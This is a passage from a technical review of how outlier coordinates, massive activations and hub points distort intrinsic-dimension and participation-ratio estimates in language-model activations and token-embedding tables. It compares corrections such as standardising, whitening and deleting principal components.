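| Chakraborty and colleagues, clipping test | 2,048 random tokens from 100 prompts | Yes | Last, by their default | Top coordinate holds 9% of variance; clipping changes almost nothing |

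Differences in layer depth explain most of the disagreement. In a separate analysis by layer, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the participation ratio and effective rank of all eight models fell to their lowest possible value in the middle layers, where essentially one direction carried all the variance. Both measures rose again towards the final layers. The clipping test apparently used the last layer, where clipping had little to correct.

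The recovery at the end fits the entropy bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed that the ordinary tokens grow in the late layers, so that the first token goes from more than a thousand times their length to less than ten times. In the 101-token example, this raises the upper limit on the effective rank from 1.001 to above 20. The software library that Chakraborty and colleagues used may also have contributed, because for these models it normally applies a final normalisation before returning the last hidden state, which makes the tokens' lengths more similar.

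Centring barely reduces the effect of a massive activation. If one token out of 101 has a huge vector and the rest are at right angles to it, subtracting the mean removes only 1/101 of that token's contribution to the total. This is why the centred measures collapse in the middle layers too. In XLNet's final layer, centring would remove the mean of 180 in coordinate 667 but leave the coordinate's large variance.

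The depth at which the collapse begins depends on the model. In the layer-by-layer profiles, the Qwen models start with high values, drop in the middle and recover at the end, while the Llama models and Mistral are already near the minimum in the first layers. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the Qwen pattern as early layers expanding the input into a diverse representation, which the middle layers then distil into a compact one. The timing of massive activations suggests a simpler explanation: a Qwen model could show high early values because the massive activations in its first token have not yet appeared. They arise in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, but around layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B and at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. However, these Qwen models are not exactly the ones in the profiles, and neither the ablation nor the timing data cover Mistral.

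## Nearest-neighbour estimates on real language models

A single extreme token or coordinate can make a variance-based measure collapse. Based on the calculations for the invented cloud, nearest-neighbour estimates should be much less sensitive to such outliers, and several studies of real models allow a partial check. The most useful measurements come from Schulte and Rügamer, who proved that Lipschitz layers cannot raise the dimension and also investigated what makes the estimates rise.

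### Why the estimates rise and fall with depth

They applied GRIDE at six scales to the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B for 10,000 WikiText prompts. In all three models, the estimates rose in the early layers and fell slightly in the later ones. The distances between neighbours grew with depth. In the early layers, the nearest neighbour moved away by about as much as the 64th, so the ratios of distances shrank towards 1, which raised the estimates. In the later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, which lowered them.

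The dimension estimate rises because the distances grow by similar amounts rather than by similar factors. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 11 units away. The ratio is 1.10, which is the median ratio in about 7 dimensions. Multiplying both distances by five would not change the ratio, but adding 40 units to each, making them 50 and 51, lowers it to 1.02, the median in 35 dimensions.

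A layer can cause such growth by adding to every activation a component that is unrelated to the existing activation and spreads over many directions. This increases the squared distance by nearly the same amount for every pair of activations. A high-variance coordinate instead adds almost nothing to the distance between activations with similar values on it and a great deal to all other distances, which pushes the ratios away from 1 and lowers the estimate. A growing outlier coordinate therefore can't explain the early rise, though it might contribute to the later fall. An outlier coordinate could explain the rise only if it were large in the first layers and then shrank relative to the other coordinates.

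Schulte and Rügamer considered several other possible explanations. They ruled out the ambient dimension because it is 4,096 in every layer of all three models. In a separate test on synthetic balls with a true dimension of 50, changing the ambient dimension also had little effect on the TwoNN and MLE estimates.

### The cone does not explain the pattern

The average cosine similarity between the last-token activations of different prompts was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. If the activations within each model have similar lengths, their shared offset is about half as long as the varying part in Llama and Mistral, and about twice as long in Pythia. The intrinsic-dimension estimates still change in much the same way through the layers of all three models.

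The comparison within each model is more convincing. Except in the last layer, the average cosine hardly changes with depth while the intrinsic-dimension estimate rises and falls, so the average cosine cannot explain those changes. This agrees with theory, because a shared offset cancels in Euclidean distances.

The comparison covers only three models, which differ in much more than anisotropy, so it can't show whether anisotropy shifts the whole curve up or down by a few dimensions. The comparison also depends on which pairs of activations are included in the average. Schulte and Rügamer point out that Viswanathan and colleagues found cosine similarity rising with depth in Llama. Viswanathan's team compared tokens from the same prompt, which share a context, so the two results are compatible.

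The average cosine also doesn't show whether any coordinate has high variance, as the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates showed. Llama's low cosine therefore doesn't rule out such a coordinate, and Pythia's high cosine could come from one coordinate or from thousands. Schulte and Rügamer did not remove or rescale any coordinate. They used last tokens, which excludes massive activations on the first token, but some models also have massive activations on delimiters such as full stops, which can be the last token of a prompt.

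### Vector length and spectral entropy

Activation lengths grew through the hidden layers of all three models, closely tracking the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model separates prompts by moving their last tokens into different regions as it adds context. But growth in length alone can't raise an estimate based only on ratios of distances. The estimate depends on the directions in which the activations spread. Lengths kept growing in the later layers while the estimates fell, and in convolutional image networks lengths tended to shrink with depth even as the estimates rose early on.

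The two researchers examined this by subtracting the mean and computing the entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of an effective rank. The entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the GRIDE estimates did. The two measures also resembled each other in image networks. The researchers propose that published "intrinsic dimension" curves mostly reflect how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions.

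This is plausible for these models, but the evidence is only that the curves have similar shapes. Any two quantities that rise and then fall will look alike, and the two kinds of measure can differ widely, as with the closed curve that has an effective rank of 100 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. A stronger test would be to change the spread of variance directly and check whether the estimate changes too.

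Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a mid-layer collapse in Pythia 6.9B and other models when they pooled all tokens of a prompt. With only the last tokens of many prompts, the entropy curve for Pythia 6.9B rises and later falls. The two sets of activations differ in more than the first token, but the contrast is consistent with the collapse coming from the first token rather than from ordinary tokens.

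Entropy also gives some indirect information about single coordinates. If one coordinate held 90% of the variance in a cloud with 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank could be at most 3.2. A strong rise in entropy is therefore evidence against one coordinate holding nearly all the variance in those layers. A coordinate with 20% of the variance would be much harder to notice, because the effective rank could still be as high as 1,280. If the other coordinates varied equally, its standard deviation would be 32 times theirs. In the invented cloud of 10,000 points, a coordinate would need a far greater spread than that to determine the neighbours by itself.

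### Earlier studies of anisotropy and dimension together

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai and colleagues (2021) measured both anisotropy and intrinsic dimension. They asked why models such as BERT work so well if their activations all lie in a narrow cone. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces within the activations, and argued that the space is locally isotropic. This local view is the relevant one for nearest-neighbour estimates, since a token's nearest neighbours are usually in its own cluster.

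In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) clustered the activations with k-means and subtracted each cluster's mean. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that their GPT-2 result differs from the earlier one because the earlier work used cosine similarity.

Centring a cluster brings its average cosine near zero, whatever its shape. For example, if the points lie along a single line, half the pairs point the same way and half point in opposite directions, so the cosines cancel even though the cluster is as anisotropic as possible. Centring would not remove the high-variance coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2.

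Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, used a measure without this weakness, the share of variance along the leading direction after subtracting the mean. Their token vectors came from English Wikipedia, in batches of at least 4,096. The share was highest in the middle layers of decoders, which generate text from left to right, and more even across the layers of encoders such as BERT. If the batches included first tokens, massive activations would account for the middle-layer peak without any change in the ordinary tokens.

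Razzhigaev and colleagues also used TwoNN to follow several decoders through training. The estimate, averaged over all layers, rose sharply and later declined, and two other local estimators gave similar curves. Anisotropy grew during the rise and was roughly stable during the decline. A coordinate with growing variance should have lowered the estimate during the rise, so neither phase looks like an effect of anisotropy. However, the team did not test this by removing the leading direction, and an average over layers could conceal opposite changes at different depths.

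They interpret the two phases as a model first expanding information into more dimensions and then compressing it into concepts. The curves show that a strong leading direction and a rising TwoNN estimate can occur in the same model at the same time, but they don't establish this interpretation.

### The high-dimensional phase in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim based on these estimates in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They found a stretch of layers with a high estimated dimension across five language models and three text collections. The activations in these layers were the first to represent the full linguistic content of the input and to transfer well to other tasks, and activations from different models could predict one another. Models in which this stretch began earlier predicted text better.

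The team used the last token of each prompt, as did Schulte and Rügamer, who modelled their experiment on this one. A follow-up by Cheng and two other researchers, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, describes a similar method in more detail. The researchers took last-token residual-stream vectors for 10,000 random 20-word passages from the Pile, a large text collection, applied GRIDE, and averaged the results over five resamples. GRIDE normally uses Euclidean distances between the raw vectors, so a coordinate with high variance on last tokens contributes to those distances without being scaled down.

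For the follow-up, the researchers also used each layer's activations to train linear models that predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories. In the six language models, the rank correlation between a layer's estimated dimension and its success at predicting signals from electrodes in the brain was 0.82 to 0.97. For brain scans, it was 0.82 to 0.94 in five models and 0.33 in the sixth, Pythia-160M. An estimate that reflected only an arbitrary scaling of coordinates would be unlikely to correlate so strongly with an external measurement.

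Outlier coordinates may still have influenced this result. The linear models were ridge regressions, which give more weight to coordinates with large values unless the researcher standardises them first, so one coordinate could affect both sides of the correlation. The researchers also tried linear measures of dimension and found weaker relationships. This is some evidence against the proposal that nearest-neighbour estimates mostly reflect the spread of variance over linear directions, because the relationships should then have been about as strong for the linear measures.

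### Adding noise to RoBERTa's activations

Adding noise to real activations can show how fragile a dimension estimate is. *Less is More* (2025), a study of how training changes local dimension, did this with 60,000 token vectors from the last layer of RoBERTa-base, each with 768 coordinates. The text came from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues. The study added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.01 to every coordinate. It then computed TwoNN estimates for the whole cloud and within each token's 128 nearest neighbours, and averaged the local estimates.

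Both estimates rose with the noise. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the change was more than one dimension, while estimates for individual tokens typically lay between 5.5 and 8. At low noise, the local average was more stable than the estimate for the whole cloud. Even noise of 0.01 adds up over 768 coordinates. It would leave two identical vectors about 0.39 apart, since the squared distance is $2\times768\times0.01^2$.

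Adding equally strong noise to all coordinates raises the estimate, whereas a high-variance coordinate lowers it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that two coordinates supply over 90% of the average cosine similarity in RoBERTa's last layer, and the noise barely changes their size. The noise test supports the claim that small errors do not disrupt the local estimates, but it does not show how rescaling those two coordinates would affect the estimates.

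A different experiment in *Less is More* is better evidence against a coordinate artefact. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on MultiWOZ lowered the local estimates for held-out MultiWOZ text by 1.19 standard deviations, but moved those for Reddit comments and Wikipedia by about 0.1. The architecture and tokeniser stayed the same. The drop needs a cause specific to MultiWOZ text, because simply enlarging or shrinking an outlier coordinate for all text should have shifted the other estimates too.

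### Token-embedding tables and their growth with model size

Outlying points can distort an estimate as severely as outlying coordinates. The clearest case comes from token-embedding tables, which are model parameters, not activations. A table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which the model looks up before the first layer. The rows do not depend on context, and each counts once in the estimate, however rare its token is in real text.

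Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, estimated the dimension of the Pythia models' token embedding tables with MLE, using five neighbours and averaging the inverses of the local estimates. The estimate was 27 for the model with 160 million parameters and 122 for the one with 12 billion. As a baseline, the same method gave 130 for 100,000 random points from a 300-dimensional normal distribution. By this measure, the largest table would be nearly as complex as 300-dimensional noise.

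Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, reproduced these values and then removed the 10% of rows with the smallest lengths. He also tried rescaling every row to length 1 without removing any:

| Pythia model | Coordinates | All rows | Shortest 10% removed | All rows, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 10 | 11 |
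| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 17 | 17 |

After the correction, most of the growth with model size disappears. The highest value is 1.8 times the lowest, compared with 4.9 times before. Quemy calls the corrected values flat, which slightly overstates the result, since the values for the two largest models are still well above the rest.

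The correction also casts doubt on a practical recommendation by Kataiwa and colleagues. They fine-tuned the table of Pythia-410M with LoRA, which trains a compact update whose rank the user chooses, and performance jumped when the rank was near 25, their estimated dimension. If the better estimate is about 10, the match may be a coincidence.

### How a hub inflates the estimate

The cause is hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional cloud to be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Take two ordinary rows of length 1 at right angles. They are $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, apart. A very short row lies near the origin, so it is only about 1 away from both. In general, an ordinary row of length 1 is closer than the origin only if

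$$2-2\cos\theta<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \cos\theta>0.5.$$

Any token without such a close relative has the short rows as its nearest neighbours, all at almost the same distance. If the nearest is 1.004 away and the next is 1.005 away, the ratio is 1.001, which is the median ratio in about 700 dimensions. The effect is strongest for the longest rows, because the same gap is a smaller fraction of the distance.

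To check that the short rows were responsible, Quemy compared their removal with the removal of 10% of rows at random and of the longest 10%. These are the MLE estimates for some of his tables, including those of Moonshot AI's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7:

| Model | All rows | Shortest 10% removed | Random 10% removed | Longest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 10 | 37 | 39 |
| K3 | 63 | 20 | 67 | 88 |
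| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 77 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 14 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 804 | 1,004 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In eight of the eleven tables with a full set of controls, removing the shortest rows cut the estimate by 41% to 90%, while removing random rows raised it by 6% to 10%. Removing the longest rows usually raised it too, by up to 39%, though it lowered DeepSeek's by 4%. Removing the shortest rows changed the estimate less in the other three tables, those of Gemma-4, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which have no rows shorter than half the median length. The eight tables with larger drops each have between 278 and 3,924 such rows.

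A very small number of rows can distort the estimate. The Pythia-160M table has 50,304 rows, including 27 padding rows that match no token. When Quemy removed the shortest 10% but kept those 27, the estimate was 26, almost as high as the original. In the synthetic cloud, however, extreme values on 1% of the points lowered TwoNN by at most a sixth. A point far outside the cloud is rarely another point's neighbour, so it mainly distorts its own ratio, while a point in the middle can distort the ratios of thousands of others.

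A small sample usually leads to an underestimate, but it leads to an overestimate when the data contain a hub. On the untrimmed Pythia-160M table, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 161 from 1,000 random rows, 28 from 16,000 and 14 from the whole table. In a small sample, the tokens closest to most other tokens are missing, so the short rows become their nearest neighbours.

Short rows distort estimates less when the estimates use more distant neighbours. Robinson and colleagues estimated a separate dimension for each token in GPT-2's embedding table and reported a median of 389. Quemy ran their method on 4,000 tokens and got a median of 507, which fell to 41 after he removed the shortest rows. With a larger radius, removing those rows changed the median only from 46 to 57. A high-variance coordinate instead affects distant neighbours more, so comparing estimates at several scales could help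 distinguish the two problems.

The corrected values may not be the true dimensions. Rescaling and removal give different estimates in some tables. For Qwen 3.8-27B, the estimate is 34 after rescaling and 74 after removal. In GLM-4.7, 485 rows are almost zero and share one direction, so rescaling turns them into nearly the same point. The MLE estimate then rises from 71 to 90, while the TwoNN estimate falls from 40 to 15.

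Quemy added a similar clump of short rows to synthetic clouds of known dimension, and the median estimate did not change, even when the clump made up 20% of the rows. The ordinary points in those clouds may have had neighbours closer than the clump. But if Pythia's tokens really lay on a smooth surface of about 10 dimensions, most of them should also have close neighbours, and the hub should have had little effect. A vocabulary contains many pairs such as a word with and without a capital letter. When a token's nearest neighbour is very close and its second nearest is distant, the ratio of the second distance to the first is large, which lowers the estimate, so values of 10 to 17 may partly reflect such pairs.

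Nobody has yet shown that a comparable hub exists in activations. Padding rows never occur in text, and Quemy leaves tracing the short rows through the residual stream to future work. The shared offset would also place the central points of an activation cloud near its mean rather than the origin, so short length would not be the right way to identify a hub. Researchers can check for one directly by counting how often each activation is among the two nearest neighbours of another. The average count is always 2. If one activation in a cloud of 10,000 has a count of 5,000, half of the ratios that TwoNN uses depend on that point.

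## Standardising, whitening and removing outlier dimensions

Quemy's estimates for some embedding tables fell by more than half when he removed a tenth of the rows. Corrections to activations could matter just as much, but each one works on only some kinds of outlier:

| Correction | Shared offset | High-variance coordinate | Massive activation on a few tokens | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
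| Centring | Removed | Unchanged | Almost unchanged | None on Euclidean distances |
| Standardising | Removed | Reduced to variance 1 | Reduced, but so is ordinary variation in that coordinate | Enlarges coordinates that barely vary |
| Whitening | Removed | Reduced to variance 1, in any direction | Reduced | Enlarges every direction that barely varies |
| Deleting coordinates | Removed from those coordinates | Removed | Removed | Loses any information in those coordinates |
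| Deleting top principal components after centring | Removed | Removed, in any direction | Usually removed | Can delete real structure |
| Winsorising | Unchanged | Almost unchanged | Reduced, sometimes too little | Piles values up at the limit |
| Dropping tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed if no affected token remains | Changes which tokens the cloud describes |
| Scaling to unit length | Still dominates | Still dominates | Length removed, direction kept | Loses differences in length |
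| Ranking the coordinates of each vector | Limited | Limited | Limited | Makes small differences matter more |

Centring is safe because it does not change Euclidean distances or a centred covariance matrix. Most of the other corrections can change an estimate even when the data has no outliers.

Scaling to unit length helps the participation ratio when a few tokens have very long activation vectors, because it gives every token the same length. It does little about a coordinate that varies widely across all tokens. In the invented 21-coordinate cloud, a coordinate 21 with a standard deviation of 100 still accounts for about 95% of the variance after scaling.

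Ranking replaces each value in a vector with its position when the vector's values are sorted, from 1 to 768 in a model with 768 coordinates. An outlier's rank stays within this range however large its value is. A coordinate that jumps between rank 1 and rank 768 has only three times the variance of one whose ranks spread evenly. But two nearly equal coordinates can swap ranks after a tiny change in either, so ranking can amplify slight noise. It is therefore not a Lipschitz map, and it isn't guaranteed to preserve dimension.

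### Standardising depends on the axes

Standardising rescales each coordinate separately, so it fully corrects an outlier direction only if that direction lies along one coordinate. Suppose a cloud has 100 coordinates and varies along 100 perpendicular directions, 99 with variance 1 and one with variance 10,000. The participation ratio after standardising depends on how many coordinates share the outlier direction equally. These values come from the formula, not from an experiment:

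| Coordinates sharing the outlier direction | Participation ratio before | Participation ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 53 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

When all 100 coordinates share the direction, each has a variance of about 101. Standardising divides them all by the same number, so the nearest-neighbour estimates don't change either. When ten coordinates share it, standardising creates a new distortion by reducing the variance of the nine ordinary directions in those coordinates from 1 to 0.001.

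The three clouds differ only by a rotation, so their estimates are identical before standardising. Standardising can therefore create a difference between two models' estimates. A researcher can check for this by applying a random rotation to the activations before standardising. If the estimate changes a lot, it depends on the choice of axes.

Massive activations cause a different problem. Suppose a coordinate is about 900 on one token in 200 and has a standard deviation of 1 on the others. Its overall standard deviation is about 64, so standardising shrinks its standard deviation on the ordinary tokens to about 0.016, which removes almost all of its variation among them. Dropping the extreme tokens before computing the means and standard deviations avoids this.

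### Whitening enlarges the noise

Whitening handles outlier directions at any angle, because it first rotates the cloud to its principal components. But it then gives every component the same variance, including components that contain only noise. Suppose a cloud has 10 signal directions with variance 1 and 90 noise directions with variance 0.01. By simple arithmetic, its participation ratio is

$$PR=\frac{(10\times 1+90\times 0.01)^2}{10\times 1^2+90\times 0.01^2}=\frac{118.81}{10.009}\approx 11.9.$$

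After whitening, all 100 variances are 1 and the participation ratio is 100, although the cloud still has only 10 signal directions and had no outliers to correct. Full whitening always makes the participation ratio and the effective rank equal to the number of components kept, so it makes no sense to whiten before computing either.

Whitening also raises nearest-neighbour estimates. Noise accounts for 8% of the average squared distance between two points before whitening and 90% afterwards. For 10,000 normally distributed points, the distances around a typical point imply a TwoNN estimate of roughly 17 before whitening and roughly 50 afterwards. Standardising would have the same effect if the noise directions lay along the coordinate axes.

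Experiments on images suggest that noise raises intrinsic-dimension estimates. *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* (2025) added equally strong noise to every pixel and applied MLE with 30 neighbours. The estimated dimension of the pixel data rose quickly, but that of a vision transformer's embeddings of the same images stayed constant. The transformer evidently filtered out noise in its input, but that would not help if a researcher enlarged small variations in the embeddings themselves.

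*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that whitening lowered a measure of a representation's structural stability from 0.98 to 0.50, and attributes the drop to amplified noise. The measure uses cosine distance, so the drop cannot be converted into a number of dimensions.

### How many samples whitening needs

Whitening needs more activations than coordinates. For example, after centring, 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates span at most 999 directions. At least 3,097 directions therefore have zero variance, so whitening would divide by zero.

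Whitening only the 999 directions doesn't solve the problem. Write the centred table of $n$ activations as $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, its singular value decomposition, and suppose it spans all $n-1$ possible directions. The whitened table is then $\sqrt{n-1}\,U$. Since $UU^{\top}$ has $1-1/n$ on its diagonal and $-1/n$ everywhere else, the squared distance between any two whitened points is

$$(n-1)\left[2\left(1-\frac1n\right)+\frac2n\right]=2(n-1).$$

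All 1,000 points are therefore the same distance apart, about 45, so every ratio of neighbour distances is 1 and TwoNN has no finite value. The participation ratio is 999 whatever texts the activations came from.

Having slightly more samples than coordinates isn't enough either. Random-matrix theory predicts that if $D$ independent coordinates all have a true variance of 1, the variances along the principal components of $N$ samples will lie roughly between

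$$\left(1-\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(1+\sqrt{D/N}\right)^2.$$

If 4,096 coordinates have an identity covariance matrix, the eigenvalues of the covariance estimated from 10,000 independent samples range from about 0.13 to 2.69. Whitening with this estimate would stretch some directions and shrink others because of sampling error alone. With 500,000 samples, the range narrows to about 0.83 to 1.19.

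### Truncation and regularisation

Researchers usually limit the damage from small variances in one of two ways. Truncation keeps only the largest components. Regularisation keeps them all but adds a constant to each variance before dividing, so that directions with very little variance grow less. Both require a setting, and in the cloud with 10 signal and 90 noise directions the setting largely determines the answer:

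| Method | Setting | Participation ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keep 10 components | 10 |
| Truncation | Keep 50 components | 50 |
| Regularisation | Add 0.01 | 93 |
| Regularisation | Add 0.1 | 33 |
| Regularisation | Add 1 | 14 |

Keeping 10 components gives the right number here, but we chose 10 because we already knew that number. In real activations, the variances usually decline without an obvious boundary between signal and noise.

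The number of components also makes a large difference in experiments. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measured how well the known factors behind a set of images predict the features of a vision model, DINOv3. After whitening, the score fell from 0.174 with 32 components to 0.067 with 128 and 0.009 with all 768. Standardising barely changed the score, from 0.181 to 0.175. The paper attributes the decline to whitening scaling even the smallest leftover directions to unit variance. The score would also fall for a representation that encodes three factors perfectly apart from slight noise, from above 0.95 with three components to below 0.30 with 64.

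In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used whitening to find training examples similar to a target task. They fitted the whitening to Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations, which have 4,096 coordinates, using 500,000 samples. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the selected examples. Of seven settings from 128 to 4,096 components, 768 worked best.

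The best number of components to keep also varied by task. With 100,000 selected examples, keeping 512 components gave 85.2% on a programming test and 72.6% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while keeping 1,024 gave 82.8% and 80.1%. For their main results, Shu and colleagues used the better of the two settings for each test, which probably makes whitening look somewhat better than if they had fixed the setting in advance. When estimating dimension, there is no test score to use for choosing the number of components.

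### Deleting coordinates, components and tokens

Deletion avoids enlarging noise, but it requires a rule for what counts as an outlier. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) count a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight models on five classification tasks. Across all tasks and random seeds, 62 different coordinates met this criterion in BERT and 64 in RoBERTa, but only 8 in GPT-2. Deleting all of these coordinates would therefore remove far more coordinates from BERT than from GPT-2, even though the most extreme coordinate in BERT had a variance of 4.9, compared with about 3,512 in GPT-2.

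A very large outlier can also hide smaller ones. If one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 3,512 and nearly all the others have a variance of 1, the average is about 5.6 and the threshold is about 28. A coordinate with a variance of 20 falls below the threshold, but would exceed it if the largest outlier were removed.

Another rule selects coordinates by the size of their values. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, rank all the absolute values in a layer and call a coordinate an outlier if its median value is in the top 1%. This rule finds fewer than 40 coordinates in the last layer of each of their eight models. It can select a coordinate that is large but hardly varies, and deleting it would barely change Euclidean distances.

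Deleting principal components does not depend on the choice of axes. Mu and Viswanath's all-but-the-top method (2018) subtracts the mean and removes about one component for every 100 coordinates. The dimension estimate can fall or rise depending on how many components are removed. In the cloud with 10 signal and 90 noise directions, removing five components lowers the participation ratio from 12 to 7, while removing ten raises it to 90 because only noise is left.

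In many models, a single component causes most of the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. Removing the component before training and adding it back to the output reduced the error outside it by about a third. The participation ratio is also largely insensitive to variance outside a dominant component.

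Dropping the first token of each text, where massive activations are most common, seems gentler. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, which raised the highest possible participation ratio for its 4,096 coordinates from 1.06 to about 885. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same step, so the ratio could be no higher than 1.01. Using this step on both models would therefore remove most of the distortion in Llama but little of it in Qwen. Delisle and Tan explain that the step works where massive activations occur mainly at the first position.

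### Agreement with human judgements

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by measuring how well the resulting word similarities match human judgements. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on four sets of human ratings, with 4,577 word pairs in total. For every layer, they averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and correlated the cosine similarities between these averages with the human ratings.

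Standardising worked best, improving on the original vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising. Centring alone helped greatly in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with exceptionally high variance still dominated the similarities.

All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, was generally effective but left the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa poorly matched to human judgements. In RoBERTa, removing only the first component worked better. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components gave no significant improvement, however many were removed.

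After correction, the late layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle layers or better. This is good evidence that outlier coordinates had been masking information about word meaning, but it does not show that standardising gives the right dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel used rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the similarities. Squaring every distance would leave that order and the score unchanged but halve the TwoNN estimate.

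Corrections can also improve similarity scores for vectors that contain very little information. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) assigned a random vector to each token and combined these vectors into sentence embeddings. After post-processing, they came close to BERT's embeddings on sentence-similarity tasks. An improved score is therefore weak evidence that a correction has recovered the structure a model learned.

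### Estimates before and after correction

Running TwoNN or GRIDE on the same activations before and after each correction would test its effect directly. A brief, narrow search of arXiv found no study that does this for transformer activations, but it could easily have missed one.

The closest match is Quemy's work on embedding tables, which also shows how hard it is to decide how much to remove. Removing only the shortest 1% of rows sharply lowered the estimates. For GLM-4.7, the estimate was 18 after he removed the shortest 10% but rose to 78 when he put back a random quarter of those rows. For Qwen 3.8-27B, removing 20% gave 62, still well above the 34 he got by scaling every row to unit length.

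Quemy recommends reporting the estimate before and after the correction, and treating a disagreement between the two as a sign that the table has a hub. This would be sensible for activations too, although there the two estimates could also disagree because the correction amplified noise or removed real structure.

### What outlier dimensions do

Deleting outlier coordinates could also remove something the model needs. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled one coordinate in RoBERTa's layer normalisation, the step that rescales each activation, by setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in all 12 layers. This changed only 24 parameters but increased the model's loss almost fourfold. Disabling randomly chosen coordinates had almost no effect.

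Macocco and colleagues ran a similar test on the last layers of larger models. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and checked how often it correctly predicted the first token of the next word:

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
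| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

In most of these models, the outliers push predictions towards common words. Without them, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens across the passages instead of 7,504. With only the 36 outliers left, it predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" accounted for about 15,000 of the 50,000 predictions. OPT, Gemma and Stable LM fit this pattern less well.

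Token frequency also matters in BERT. According to Macocco and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues found in 2022 that more frequent input tokens had larger values in the outlier coordinates of hidden layers. When they removed these coordinates, BERT tended to predict frequent words more often, the opposite of the result for Pythia. The two teams defined outliers differently and studied different kinds of model.

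Outlier coordinates can also carry information about a task. Rudman and colleagues classified sentences with fine-tuned models, using only the coordinate with the highest variance and a simple cut-off. In GPT-2, the average accuracy over five tasks was 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. In BERT, it was 69.4%, compared with 83.6%. Other coordinates sometimes did better, and BERT's fifth-largest outlier nearly matched the full model on one task. However, fine-tuning may have put this information into the coordinates, so the results don't show that it was there beforehand.

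Massive activations seem to have another role, connected with attention sinks. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether they arise because the residual stream must both serve as working memory and supply the final answer. Small models trained with a separate, protected channel for the answer still developed an outlier in that channel, with values on the first token averaging 3.4 times those on all tokens. A stronger penalty on writing to the channel increased this ratio to 4.7.

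Vemula concludes that massive activations probably serve a function, but the evidence for this is limited. The protected channel receives its content from the working channel, which has an outlier in the same coordinate, so the model may have copied the outlier from there. In the standard model, the same ratio was only 1.01, so its main outlier did not favour the first token. Another version of the model with a modified attention mechanism had a much smaller outlier and no clear loss in performance. The largest model had 290 million parameters, and each configuration was trained only once.

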